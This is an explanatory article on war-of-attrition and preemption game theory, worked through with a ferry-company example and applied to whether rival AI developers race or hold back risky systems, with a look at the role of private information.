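# Wars of attrition and mutual restraint among AI developers

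## What is a war of attrition?

In game theory, a war of attrition is a contest in which each side suffers losses for as long as it stays in, and the side that stays longer gets the better outcome. Biologists devised the model in the 1970s to explain how animals settle disputes without fighting. Economists then applied it to strikes, price wars and firms that stay in a declining industry. It is also relevant to companies building advanced AI, since each may want to hold back a dangerous system but lose money for as long as it does.

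Two ferry companies, Red and Blue, can illustrate a war of attrition. They serve a crossing that has enough passengers for only one of them. While both sail, each loses $1 million a month. Once one withdraws, the other has the crossing to itself, which is worth $12 million more to it than withdrawing would have been. They cannot split the route, and neither can force the other out. Each company can decide only how long to keep losing money.

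Game theorists call the companies players. The monthly loss is the holding cost, the 12 million is the prize, and withdrawing is the concession that ends the contest. A player's strategy is a plan for when to concede if the rival is still sailing. Two plans form an equilibrium when neither player could do better by changing only its own plan. In this version, each company knows the other's cost and prize; contests with hidden costs turn out differently.

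### How long two equal sides hold out

Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, showed that no fixed date for leaving can work when the two sides are alike, because some other plan always beats it. Suppose both companies plan to hold out for exactly five months. A company that switched to five months and a day would win every time at almost no extra expense, so both have reason to plan for longer. But if both plan for seven months, and chance decides which of them leaves first, each spends 7 million for an even chance at 12 million. That is an average loss of 1 million, so a company would do better to leave on the first day.

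A mixed strategy, which is a plan with a random element, does work. Instead of setting a date to give way, the company has a certain chance of doing so in each short stretch of time. Its concession rate is the chance per unit of time that it gives way, given that it has not done so yet.

To find the rate, consider Red's choice between conceding now and staying for one more short stretch, dt. Staying costs Red c × dt, where c is its holding cost. If Blue's concession rate is λ, then Blue gives way during that stretch with probability λ × dt, and Red collects the prize v. Staying therefore brings in λ × v × dt on average. If this is more than the cost, Red will certainly stay, and if it is less, Red should leave at once. Red is willing to leave the matter to chance only when the two are equal:

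λ × v = c, and so λ = c/v.

The same reasoning applies to Blue, so Red must also concede at the rate c/v. With a prize of 12 and a cost of 1 a month, each company's rate is 1/12 a month, or a little over 8 percent.

The contest ends as soon as either company gives way, so the two rates add up to 2c/v. The average length is the inverse, v/(2c), or six months. Half of such contests would end within a little over four months, and about one in seven would last more than a year. Because the rates stay constant, a contest that has lasted a year has, on average, another six months to run. The 12 million each company has lost by then should not affect what it does next.

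Neither company gains anything on average. Each has a one-in-two chance of winning, which is worth 6 million, and spends 6 million in the six months the contest lasts. Together they spend exactly what the route is worth. Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, call this lack of any average gain "rather unsatisfactory", since a contestant would do just as well never to enter.

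Maynard Smith granted that an expected gain of zero looks odd, since animals that used up all the energy in their food by contesting it would starve. But the prize is only the difference between winning and losing. For a bird driven from a territory, that is the difference in value between that territory and the next best one it can find, and a bird with an expected gain of zero still has the next best one to fall back on.

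A better exit option therefore both shrinks the prize and raises the holding cost. *Wars of Attrition* (Levin 2004), a set of lecture notes, defines the prize as the value of winning minus the value of conceding. The holding cost is the out-of-pocket loss plus the interest a side forgoes by delaying what it would collect from conceding. If Red could sell its boats for a higher price, it would gain less by winning instead of conceding, and each month of delay would cost it more.

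Maynard Smith argued that a company could not shorten the contest by announcing how long it means to stay. If the longer announced time won, everyone would claim they would stay for ever, and nobody would have reason to believe them. He cited a 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish as evidence. Their contests varied widely in length, and the eventual loser behaved much like the eventual winner until close to the end. Both observations fit the model, although differences in the fish's hidden stamina could produce the same variation in length.

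The original argument had a gap. In *Chris Cannings*, a review of the mathematician's work, his former students Bishop, Broom and Southwell (2019) recall that Maynard Smith mentioned the gap to Cannings but had no doubt about the answer. Cannings took this as a challenge. He and Bishop, then a doctoral student, found the full solution and in 1978 published a general version in which the cost and the prize may change during the contest. The concession rate at any moment is then the cost of staying a little longer divided by the prize at that moment. If the ferry companies' losses doubled in the second year, each company's concession rate would double from then on. Halving the prize would have the same effect.

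### Why the side with higher costs wins more often

Now suppose Red loses 2 million a month while Blue still loses 1 million, and the prize is worth 12 million to each. In the mixed equilibrium, Red wins two times out of three, even though it loses money twice as fast.

As before, Red is willing to wait only if Blue's concession rate times 12 equals Red's cost of 2, so Blue must concede at a rate of 1/6 a month. Blue's cost is still 1, so Red's rate stays at 1/12. Blue's rate is twice Red's, so Blue concedes first in two contests out of three.

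| | Each loses 1 million a month | Red loses 2 million, Blue 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Red's concession rate per month | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Blue's concession rate per month | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Average length | 6 months | 4 months |
| Red's chance of winning | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Expected gain for each side | 0 | 0 |

The result follows from the indifference condition. A side's concession rate has to keep its rival willing to wait, so it depends on the rival's cost, not its own. If Red's losses double, Red behaves as before, but Blue has to concede faster, because otherwise Red would leave at once and the mixed equilibrium would no longer hold. Red then wins more often, but a company could not profit by running up its own losses this way, because Red wins two thirds of 12 million on average, or 8 million, and loses the same amount over an average of four months at 2 million a month.

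Unequal prizes have the same effect as unequal costs. In Levin's example, both sides incur a cost of 1 per unit of time, one values the prize at 5 and the other at 10, and the side that values it less wins two thirds of the time. Levin finds this "a bit odd", and *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005) calls such an equilibrium "quirky". Levin suggests that it may be more realistic for the weaker side to drop out immediately. *Wage Strikes in 1880s America* (Geraghty and Wiseman, 2007) notes that the effect of costs is reversed when neither side knows the other's costs.

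These doubts seem justified. Blue is indifferent between conceding and holding out, so it has no reason of its own to concede at a rate of 1/6 a month rather than any other. The equilibrium requires that rate because it keeps Red indifferent too. This may be an acceptable description of a population of animals, where natural selection can adjust the frequencies, but it is hard to expect of two companies that meet once.

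### When one side yields at once

The same game has equilibria in which nobody waits. Suppose that Blue will never withdraw and Red knows it. Red can only lose by staying, so it leaves on the first day. Blue's plan to stay therefore costs it nothing, and Blue has no reason to change it. The roles can also be reversed, with Red staying even though its costs are twice Blue's. Either way, as Levin points out, nobody wastes any money on the contest.

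Hendricks, Weiss and Wilson (1988), in *The War of Attrition in Continuous Time with Complete Information*, found all the equilibria for sides whose payoffs may differ. In the contest they define, a side gets less from conceding the longer it waits, and at any moment it does better if the other side concedes first. They found that there is often a continuum of mixed equilibria between the extremes. In each, one side (never both) may concede at the start with some probability, and if it does not, the contest proceeds at the usual rates. For instance, if Red leaves on the first day with a probability of 30 percent, Blue's expected gain is 3.6 million and Red's is still zero. Any other percentage would also work. Costs of 2 and 1 are therefore compatible with Red certainly winning, Red certainly losing, and everything in between.

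The theory alone cannot predict which of these outcomes will occur, because each depends on what the two sides expect of each other, and something besides the costs and the prize must determine those expectations.

Maynard Smith showed that even a trivial difference between the contestants can settle the contest. Suppose that both can see which of them arrived first, and that the later one always gives way. If each is the first to arrive half the time, the ferry companies earn 6 million per contest on average under this convention, compared with nothing in the mixed equilibrium, and a company that ignored the convention would do worse. The opposite convention, under which the first to arrive gives way, is just as stable once established.

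In an experiment with hamadryas baboons, the zoologist Hans Kummer put a male with an unfamiliar female for fifteen minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male avoided a fight and left the pair alone. Kummer later reversed the two males' roles with another female, and again the male who was there first kept her. Since each male deferred to the other, a difference in strength cannot explain who yielded.

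Economists have mostly looked for ways to get a single equilibrium from the model itself. Georgiadis, Kim and Kwon (2019) observe in *The Absence of Attrition in the War of Attrition under Complete Information* that much of the literature has concentrated on mixed equilibria, even though others exist. In *Reputation and Patience in the "War of Attrition"*, Kornhauser, Rubinstein and Wilson allow for some "irrational" play, such as simply waiting, and show that this can leave one equilibrium, in which the weaker side concedes immediately. Myatt argues that a player loses nothing by threatening to stay for ever if the rival always leaves at once. If each side has a small chance of failing to leave when it means to, a weak player stands to lose a lot by making that threat.

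It is more believable that the weaker side yields, which is the opposite of what the mixed equilibrium predicts. But this result comes from the added assumption, and Kornhauser and colleagues state that it depends on which irrational strategies the model includes.

Deadlines also reduce the number of possible outcomes. Suppose everyone knows that Red will run out of money in month ten. Blue will not leave in month nine, since the prize is so close, so Red gains nothing by staying through month nine. The same argument applies to month eight and every earlier month, so Red should leave on the first day. Hendricks and colleagues similarly conclude that most economic contests with a fixed end date should not be expected to have a mixed equilibrium unless the two sides are alike.

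### The opposite case: preemption games

Park and Smith (2008) sort economic models of timing into two classes. In a war of attrition, delay harms the players, but each prefers that the others act first. In a preemption game, the player that moves first gets the better outcome. Hopenhayn and Squintani give the timing of patent applications as an example of preemption. A firm might like to improve its invention before filing, but a rival that files first may take the patent.

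The ferry companies would be in a preemption game if neither had opened yet, the town on the far shore were growing, and whoever opened first would keep the route. Both would earn more by waiting for the town to grow. But if Blue plans to open in June, Red gains by opening in May, and then Blue gains by opening in April. This continues until opening is so early, and so unprofitable, that being first is worth no more than being second. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) derives this result for two firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. However, it also shows that if the gain from moving first is small enough, it is an equilibrium for both firms to adopt late.

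The same rivalry can be a race to move first at one time and a war of attrition at another. Hendricks and colleagues describe a model of technology adoption in which moving first is an advantage at the beginning and following is an advantage later. Park and Smith find that when the two kinds of phase adjoin, a rush to move first ends the war of attrition sooner than it would end on its own.

### Developing, using and deploying an AI system

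Which contest two AI companies are in depends partly on which of their decisions one considers. Developing a system means training and testing it. Using it internally means that only the company's own staff have access, for example to write code or do research towards the next system. Deploying it means giving access to customers or the public. A company can stop at any of these stages. It may finish a system and never release it, or keep one in-house for months while it trains a successor. So a company that delays deployment has not necessarily slowed its development, and a rival that sees no release cannot conclude that no system exists. Whether a company has conceded therefore depends on whether the contest was over development or deployment.

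## Is holding back a risky AI system a war of attrition?

Holding back is a war of attrition if each developer would rather deploy eventually than wait forever, but would prefer that its rival deploy first. Either condition may fail. The first company to deploy may take most of the customers, in which case both will hurry to deploy. Or the system may look so dangerous that neither company has a reason to deploy it as long as the other holds back.

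The answer depends on what a developer expects if it deploys first, if it deploys second, and if nobody deploys. There are four main cases:

- In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back.
- In a coordination problem, each prefers to hold back if the other does, and to race if the other races.
- In a preemption game, deploying first is worth more than deploying second.
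- In a waiting game, deploying second is worth more. This is the war of attrition.

The prisoner's dilemma and the coordination problem are about whether to go ahead, while preemption and waiting games are about when. Two developers can therefore face a coordination problem and a preemption game at the same time.

### Whether to race at all

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model in which several teams compete to build the first transformative AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. More teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if success depends more on taking risks than on skill. Surprisingly, teams may also take more risks when they know how far their rivals have got. But each team in the model chooses its level of safety only once, so it can't watch a rival and respond.

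*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) for the research organisation RAND, shows how the same race can be either a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each choose a baseline or accelerated pace, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. The winner gets A and the other gets B. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance x of winning, which is less than one half. A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x) × (A − B) in expected reward but loses c.

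Suppose that winning is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and x is one quarter. Accelerating alone then adds 20 to a country's expected reward. If the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which both accelerate and each ends up with 50 instead of the 60 it would get if both kept to the baseline. If the shared cost is 30, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. A country loses 10 by accelerating alone, so it prefers to hold back if its rival does. But if its rival accelerates, both bear the 30 anyway, and the country is 20 better off accelerating too.

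Abraham and colleagues find that, in a version with many rounds, restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and developers earn more in the meantime at the slower pace.

A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, makes a similar division based on how likely the winner is to lose control of its system. It assumes that winning the race gains a side as much as losing would cost it, and that the first superintelligent system settles the outcome for everyone. A side whose rival has paused will pause too if the expected loss from catastrophe exceeds the expected gain from winning. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens when the probability of losing control is above 10 percent. The race is then a stag hunt, a coordination problem in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each will race if it expects the other to.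 At lower probabilities, it is a prisoner's dilemma.

The essay is partly a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the probability of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. According to the essay, a threshold of 50 percent is right only if catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. How bad losing the race would be does not affect the threshold, because a side whose rival has paused is not in a race. The threshold rises with the value of winning, and one commenter objected that leaders may value winning far more than assumed in the essay, for instance if they expect superintelligence to save them from dying of old age.

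The essay's title is too strong, since its own model contains a prisoner's dilemma at low probabilities. The RAND model likewise contains a coordination problem at high costs, so the disagreement is mostly about the numbers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes them on other grounds, arguing that the benefits of winning may be smaller than racers think and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

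These models treat the two sides as equals. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one state be ahead of the other and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If a catastrophe would be harmful enough, both states pause. If it would be less harmful and the two states are nearly level, a race may be the only stable outcome, because skimping on safety is then most likely to decide who wins. With a wider gap, the leader may pause because it fears catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. The leader's pause is therefore poor evidence that its rival will pause too.

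A coordination problem need not involve attrition. If two developers are holding back and each is sure the other will continue to, neither wants to deploy. A war of attrition can arise when that assurance is missing. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), when firms learn late that a rival has stopped, each wants to stop second. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that racing and pacing can both be equilibria at intermediate levels of risk.

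### When deploying first pays

The first company to release a new kind of system can sign up customers who will later find it a nuisance to switch. Other firms build products on the system, its users supply data for improving it, and its conventions may become the standard.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, models two firms deciding when to release an AI system. Quality improves with development time, with diminishing returns, and the first firm to release gets more than half of the market. If each year of work closes 63 percent of the remaining gap to perfect quality, and firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, a monopolist would release after about 29 months. Under the same assumptions, Qi's formula for two firms gives a first release after a little under nine months if the first firm gets 60 percent of the market, and after less than four months if it gets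 75 percent.

The model here assumes that moving first brings a permanent advantage, so even a slight advantage is enough to set off a rush. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, a slight advantage need not set off a rush, because a rival can adopt the technology too, which limits how long the lead lasts. Whether a small advantage leads a developer to stop holding back its system therefore depends on how soon the other developer could release its own and how many customers it could win back.

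One might expect the prospect of a disaster to stop such a rush. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it will not if the disaster would hit both sides equally. Tan's model borrows from the theory of real options, which treats an irreversible investment as something one may make now or later. Let V be the value of a safe system, π the probability that it is safe, D each side's loss in a disaster, I the cost of deploying, and S the share of the value that goes to the side that did not deploy first. The expected payoffs are:

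Deploying first: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Coming second: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out when a developer compares them. Suppose the system is worth 40 and is 80 percent likely to be safe, each side loses 200 in a disaster, deploying costs 10, and the first to deploy gets all of the system's value. Deploying first then has an expected value of −18, and coming second has an expected value of −40. A developer that expects its rival to deploy will therefore try to deploy first, even though it expects a loss. With the other figures unchanged, this happens whenever the system is worth between 12.5 and 62.5. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

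But the comparison leaves out the possibility that neither developer deploys, which would be worth zero to each and so better than −18. If each could be confident that the other would hold back, holding back would be an equilibrium even in the middle of Tan's region. Tan concedes much of this in a reply to Abraham and colleagues, saying that their model describes the choice before a race begins, while Tan's describes a race already under way, in which each side assumes the other will accelerate. The result is best read as a claim about expectations, that fear of a shared disaster cannot deter a developer that believes the risk will exist whatever it does.

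Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar result with a different model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. Above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

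However, they also find that a firm that can credibly commit to moving more slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. This conclusion is more hopeful than Tan's, and it follows from letting firms choose their speed instead of only whether to deploy before a rival.

In Tan's equations, the disaster terms no longer cancel when a developer thinks it is more careful than its rival, because it believes a disaster is more likely if the rival goes first. If the developer puts its own chance of a safe deployment at 80 percent and its rival's at 70, and counts a disaster as a loss of 200, the advantage of going first rises by 20. This increase grows with the size of the loss, so a developer that fears a worse disaster has more reason to hurry.

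### When deploying second pays

Economists have long studied races and waiting games together, as in Dasgupta's 1988 article *Patents, Priority and Imitation or, the Economics of Races and Waiting Games*. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a large enough second-mover advantage would change their game. An AI developer could gain such an advantage from several sources.

The most important advantage of going second may be information. If the first system to reach the public causes accidents, other developers can see what went wrong before they release their own. Thijssen, Huisman and Kort (2003), in *The Effects of Information on Strategic Investment and Welfare*, model two firms that are unsure whether a project is good. Once one invests, both find out, and the other invests only if the project is good. The firms wait if this information is worth more than the leader's larger market share,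 and otherwise rush to invest first.

Suppose an investment costs 40. A good project brings in 100 for the first firm to invest and 70 for the second, while a bad one brings in nothing. The second firm sees how the first firm's investment turns out and invests only if the project is good. If both firms think the project has a 50 percent chance of being good, investing first has an expected value of 10 and investing second 15, so each firm prefers to wait. At 70 percent, the values are 30 and 21, so each prefers to go first. The preference switches at about 57 percent. A war of attrition can therefore become a preemption game if enough encouraging signs arrive before either firm invests. Reassuring safety tests could have this effect on AI developers, reducing the expected harm from a release but also leading developers who had been holding back to rush to release first.

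A company can benefit from the lessons of a rival's accident only if it survives the accident. The model of Thijssen and colleagues fits faulty products, security breaches and misuse, where the firm that went first bears most of the loss, but not a catastrophe that would ruin everyone, including the second developer.

Liability also makes first place less attractive. Tan proposes that a developer post money in advance and forfeit it if it deploys an unsafe system. Only the developer that deploys bears this loss, so it does not cancel out when first place is compared with second. In the example with a system worth 40, a penalty of 110 would make deploying first no better than coming second. That would remove the reason to hurry, but it would not create a war of attrition, because deploying first and coming second would both still be worse than nobody deploying. Public scrutiny can also work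 like a penalty, if regulators and journalists examine the first system of its kind most closely and later ones are released under settled rules.

Cheap imitation is another reason to wait. *Dynamic competition and intellectual property rights in a model of product development* (Billette de Villemeur, Ruble and Versaevel, 2019) finds that attrition occurs when demand is volatile and growing fast, and examines how expensive the law should make copying. An AI developer that releases a system lets rivals study the system's behaviour and train their own systems on its answers. This matters most to a company that has yet to pay for development, because one with a finished system can save little by copying.

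Suppose two developers each have a finished system and lose $10 million for every month they hold it back. Overall, deploying second is worth $60 million more than deploying first. In the mixed equilibrium, each developer deploys at a rate equal to the monthly holding cost divided by this $60 million prize, which is one in six per month. The combined rate is one in three per month, so the restraint lasts three months on average. As with the ferry companies, there are also equilibria in which one side deploys on the first day.

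If deploying first were instead worth $60 million more than deploying second, the restraint would end, and each developer would bring its release forward, as the ferry companies did when both wanted to open first. The monthly losses are the same in both examples, so the change in behavior comes from whether going first or second is worth more.

With more than two developers, a hold may end more abruptly. In *Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment*, Chamley and Gale (1994) study many players who each know something about whether an investment is worthwhile and reveal it by investing. Nobody gains a larger share by being first or second, but players still wait to see what others do. Beyond a certain number of players, adding more only increases the number who delay. In the limit, a period of low investment ends in either a surge or a collapse. According to Ohio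 State University lecture notes on the model, the delay uses up everything the players could have gained by watching each other, much as waiting uses up the prize in a war of attrition. By this reasoning, if no AI company releases a certain kind of system for a long time, each may only be waiting for another to try it, and one successful release could lead to several more.

### The two contests

AI developers can be in two different wars of attrition. If they are holding back their systems, the first to deploy concedes, and if they are racing, the first to stop concedes. Racing has its own holding cost, which includes spending on computers and staff and the risk of an accident. The prize is what a developer gains if its rival drops out first.

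The same arithmetic applies to racing and to holding back. If racing costs each developer $10 million a month and outlasting the other is worth $60 million, the race lasts three months on average. Doubling the monthly cost shortens this dangerous race to an average of six weeks. With the same figures, doubling the cost of holding back would also cut the average hold from three months to six weeks, but that would shorten a period of safety.

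| Change for both developers | Contest over who stops first | Contest over who deploys first |
|---|---|---|
| Higher holding cost | Racing ends sooner | Restraint ends sooner |
| Larger prize for outlasting the rival | Racing lasts longer | Restraint lasts longer |
| More uncertainty about payoffs, if conceding is hard to undo | Racing tends to last longer | Restraint tends to last longer |

The prize in the table is the difference in value between the two places, not the value of the whole market. If demand for AI doubles, a developer loses more in sales for each month it holds back, and being first may become more valuable too. Both changes would weaken restraint, even though the market is worth more.

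Uncertainty matters more in both contests because a developer cannot easily reverse its decision. A developer that stops racing may lose its best researchers, so it has reason to continue until it knows more about what the technology is worth. A developer deciding whether to publish a system for anyone to download has reason to wait until it knows more about the dangers, because it cannot recall the system afterwards.

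A policy that improves safety in one contest can therefore reduce it in the other. If a government paid part of developers' monthly losses, companies could hold back a dangerous system for longer, but they could also keep racing to build one for longer. The same company may be doing both, keeping a finished system in-house while it hurries to train the next, so the money would support both activities unless the government tied it to one of them.

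## How does private information change who gives way?

The ferry companies knew exactly what each other stood to gain and lose, but real rivals usually have to guess. Each has private information, which is knowledge about its own costs, prize or plans that the other lacks. In the mixed equilibrium with known prizes, the side that valued the prize less was more likely to win, but the side that values it more tends to win when each knows only its own prize.

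### How long each side holds out

Suppose each side loses 1 per unit of time while it waits, and knows its own prize, v, but not its rival's. Both know how likely prizes of different sizes are. Let F(x) be the chance that a prize is smaller than x, and f(x) the density of prizes around x. In a symmetric equilibrium, both sides follow the same rule, T(v), which gives the time at which a side with prize v gives way.

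A side with a larger prize will wait longer. So when a side with prize v is about to leave, any rival with a smaller prize has already left, and the remaining rival must have a prize above v. If the side waits until the moment at which a slightly larger prize, v + dv, would make it leave, the extra time costs T′(v) × dv. The rival leaves during that time with probability f(v) × dv / (1 − F(v)), and the side then collects v. It should leave when the cost and the expected benefit are equal:

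T′(v) = v × f(v) / (1 − F(v))

A side with a prize of zero leaves at once, so T(v) is the sum of these small steps from zero up to v:

T(v) = ∫₀ᵛ x f(x) / (1 − F(x)) dx

If all prizes between 0 and 1 are equally likely, a side with a prize of v holds out for T(v) = −v − ln(1 − v) units of time. A side with a prize of 0.5 holds out for 0.19 units. A side with a prize of 0.9 holds out for 1.40, about seven times as long, though its prize is less than twice as large.

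Suppose the route could be worth anything from zero to $12 million to each ferry company, and each still loses $1 million a month.

| Value of the route to a company | It gives way after | Contests that last this long | Rival's concession rate at that point | Average time still to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million | 0.5 months | 56% | 1/3 a month | 3 months |
| $6 million | 2.3 months | 25% | 1/6 a month | 4 months |
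| $9 million | 7.6 months | 6% | 1/9 a month | 5 months |
| $10.8 million | 16.8 months | 1% | 1/10.8 a month | 5.6 months |

The company that values the route more always wins in this equilibrium, and higher costs are now a disadvantage. Geraghty and Wiseman point out that only the ratio of a side's prize to its cost matters. A company that values the route at $9 million would normally stay for 7.6 months. If its losses doubled without its rival knowing, it would leave after little more than one month.

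The concession rate is still the cost divided by the prize, as it was when both prizes were known. But the relevant prize is now that of a company about to leave, which rises as companies with small prizes drop out, so the rate falls over time. With a known prize of 12 million, the rate stayed at 1/12 a month, and a contest always had another six months to run on average. When prizes are private, the average contest lasts only two months, but one that has already lasted 7.6 months runs for another five on average.

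A long contest is therefore evidence that both sides are strong. At the start, each company expects the route to be worth 6 million to its rival, on average. If the rival is still sailing after 2.3 months, the estimate rises to 9 million. A company's own past losses remain irrelevant to its decision, but the losses its rival has accepted matter because they indicate how much the rival values the route.

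Private information also removes an objection to the mixed equilibrium, that an indifferent company has no reason to concede at one rate rather than another. If the route is worth between 11 and 12 million to each company, the concession rate stays between 1/12 and 1/11 a month, almost the same as before. But each company now leaves on a definite date that depends on how much the route is worth to it, and the date seems random only to its rival, which doesn't know that value.

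Among AI developers, this selection has opposite effects in the two contests. In a contest over who stops first, the developers that expect least from winning drop out early, so a long race is between those that are hardest to discourage. In a contest over who deploys first, the developers with the most to lose from waiting deploy early, so a hold that survives its first months is likely to last longer than expected at the start. Both conclusions assume that costs and prizes stay the same. A developer that runs short of money may give way however patient it was before.

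### Rivals that never yield

*Multiplicity of Equilibria in the War of Attrition with Two-Sided Asymmetric Information* (Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero, 2026) shows that when both sides have private information, there is always a continuum of equilibria, even if the two sides look identical beforehand. In one of the unequal equilibria that Nalebuff and Riley found, a company with a route worth 6 million holds out for about three and a half months if it is Red, but for less than a month and a half if it is Blue, only because both companies expect Red to be more aggressive.

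A small chance that either side will never yield removes this ambiguity. Sorokin and Winter (2026) explain why in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*. Without that chance, the side with the largest possible prize would hold out without limit, so there is no last exit date that the two sides' plans must share. With it, an ordinary company knows that any rival still there after a certain date will never leave, so it has no reason to stay past that date. The last ordinary Red and the last ordinary Blue must therefore leave at the same time, and only one pair of plans has this property. If the two sides look alike, both follow the same rule in that pair, however small the chance of never yielding becomes.

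A rival that never gives way can be rational. In *A Theory of Exit in Duopoly* (1986), Fudenberg and Tirole suppose that a firm's costs may be low enough for it to make money even while sharing the market, so it has no reason to leave. Such rivals also exist in practice. In 11 of the 1,108 strikes that Geraghty and Wiseman studied, the employer permanently replaced every striker and the strike never ended.

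When a rival might be too stubborn ever to leave, an ordinary company benefits from being mistaken for a stubborn one. Suppose both ferry companies again know the route is worth 12 million, but each thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the other will never leave. If both are still sailing after a year, that chance has risen to 14 percent, and after two years to 37 percent. By the end of the third year, every ordinary company has left.

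Now suppose Blue puts the chance that Red is stubborn at 10 percent instead of 5. Red would then convince Blue that it is stubborn before Blue could do the same to Red, so an ordinary Blue has less reason to begin. In equilibrium, Blue leaves on the first day half of the time. The five-percentage-point increase in Blue's estimate gains Red 6 million on average, even if Red is ordinary.

Abreu and Gul (2000) built a theory of bargaining on this logic in *Bargaining and Reputation*. Either bargainer may be the kind that always insists on a fixed share, so ordinary bargainers make the same demands and wait to see who gives in. Maynard Smith had argued that announcing a plan to hold out for a long time is useless because anyone can do it. Holding out is more persuasive because it costs money and ordinary companies gradually give up.

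Who gives way can depend more on what each side initially believes about the other's prize than on the prizes themselves. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, considers two sides whose prizes come from different distributions. Even a small difference between the distributions makes the side that seems weaker concede quickly, including when its actual prize is larger. The side that seems stronger is the one thought more likely to have a very large prize, so greater uncertainty about a side's prize tends to make that side seem stronger.

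This is consistent with the rule that the side with the larger prize wins, because that rule applies when the two sides look alike. When they look different, the weaker-looking side gives way, even if its prize is larger. In the 2005 version, Myatt concluded that players may gain more by appearing to value the prize highly than by raising its value to them. The result is weaker outside the limiting case. If there is an appreciable chance that a side never leaves, the weaker-looking side exits rapidly rather than instantly, and two sides that look nearly alike still fight.

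Myatt's result gives AI developers a reason for secrecy beyond protecting trade secrets. A rival has more reason to stop racing first if it cannot rule out that the developer would race for ever. Likewise, when each developer is waiting for the other to take the risk of deploying first, a developer whose reserves and patience are unknown may persuade its rival to do so.

### What people do in experiments

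Few people could solve for T(v), so it is unclear whether anyone behaves this way. *War of Attrition* (Oprea, Wilson and Zillante, 2010) tested Fudenberg and Tirole's model on nearly 200 people, who played about 3,800 contests in pairs. Each person earned 100 points a second while both stayed in a market, and 400 a second once the other had left. Each also had a running cost that the other could not see. Players could leave at any moment but could not return, and each second the round had a 1 percent chance of ending.

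In the later rounds, the higher-cost person left first in 76 percent of pairs and the lower-cost person did in 18 percent. In the rest, the round ended before anyone left. When the costs were far apart, the higher-cost person left first almost every time. The median gap between actual and predicted leaving times was zero.

The experiment also tested how people respond to rivals who have no reason to leave because they can make money while sharing the market. In half of the sessions, costs ranged from 95 to 405 points, so fewer than 2 percent of people were in that position. In the other half, costs ranged from 40 to 460, and about 14 percent were. As the theory predicts, people gave up sooner when such rivals were more common.

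Whether staying in the market meant losing money or forgoing money that could be earned outside it made no significant difference to when people gave way, even though people often react more strongly to losses than to missed gains. This matters for AI because much of the cost of holding back a system is sales the developer never makes.

*Less fighting than expected* (Hörisch and Kirchkamp, 2008) found a larger departure from the theory. Its 282 participants at the University of Mannheim competed for a prize of 100 points, and each knew only their own cost per second. People with higher costs again left sooner. But in the version where participants watched their costs rise in real time, they held out about 18 percent less than predicted, and they did not move closer to the prediction over 24 rounds. In the version where participants set a limit in advance, the shortfall was about 8 percent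 and not statistically significant.

People behaved much the same when they changed partners every round, so tacit restraint between repeat partners probably doesn't explain why contests were shorter when people hadn't set their limits in advance. Risk aversion probably doesn't explain it either, because in theory it should shorten contests whether or not people set limits in advance. Hörisch and Kirchkamp leave the difference unexplained. If companies behave similarly, a developer that reviews its losses every month will give way sooner than one whose board fixed a limit at the start.

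The theory predicted behavior less well when players knew one another's costs. Oprea and colleagues cite an experiment by Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman (2004) in which three such players each waited for someone else to volunteer. The player who the theory predicted would volunteer did so only 41 percent of the time. The evidence for the model is therefore better where costs are private, which is also the more realistic case, although students playing for about $15 may behave differently from companies with billions at stake.

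### What AI developers have reason to hide

One obvious piece of private information is how close a developer is to its next system. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argue that both states and companies have a strong incentive to conceal their capabilities in order to win. But a developer with a long lead may want its rivals to know, hoping they will give up. A developer's silence could therefore mean that it is behind, or that it is level with its rivals and does not want to provoke them.

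A developer's safety results affect what it expects to lose by deploying. During a hold, a developer with alarming results will be content to wait, and may keep the results from its investors and regulators. This silence is dangerous if its rival has built a similar system and has not found the same fault.

In either contest, a company should give way at once if its rival knows when the company's money will run out. A company that is short of cash therefore has reason to hide the shortage by continuing to spend as though it were rich, even though its money will then run out sooner.

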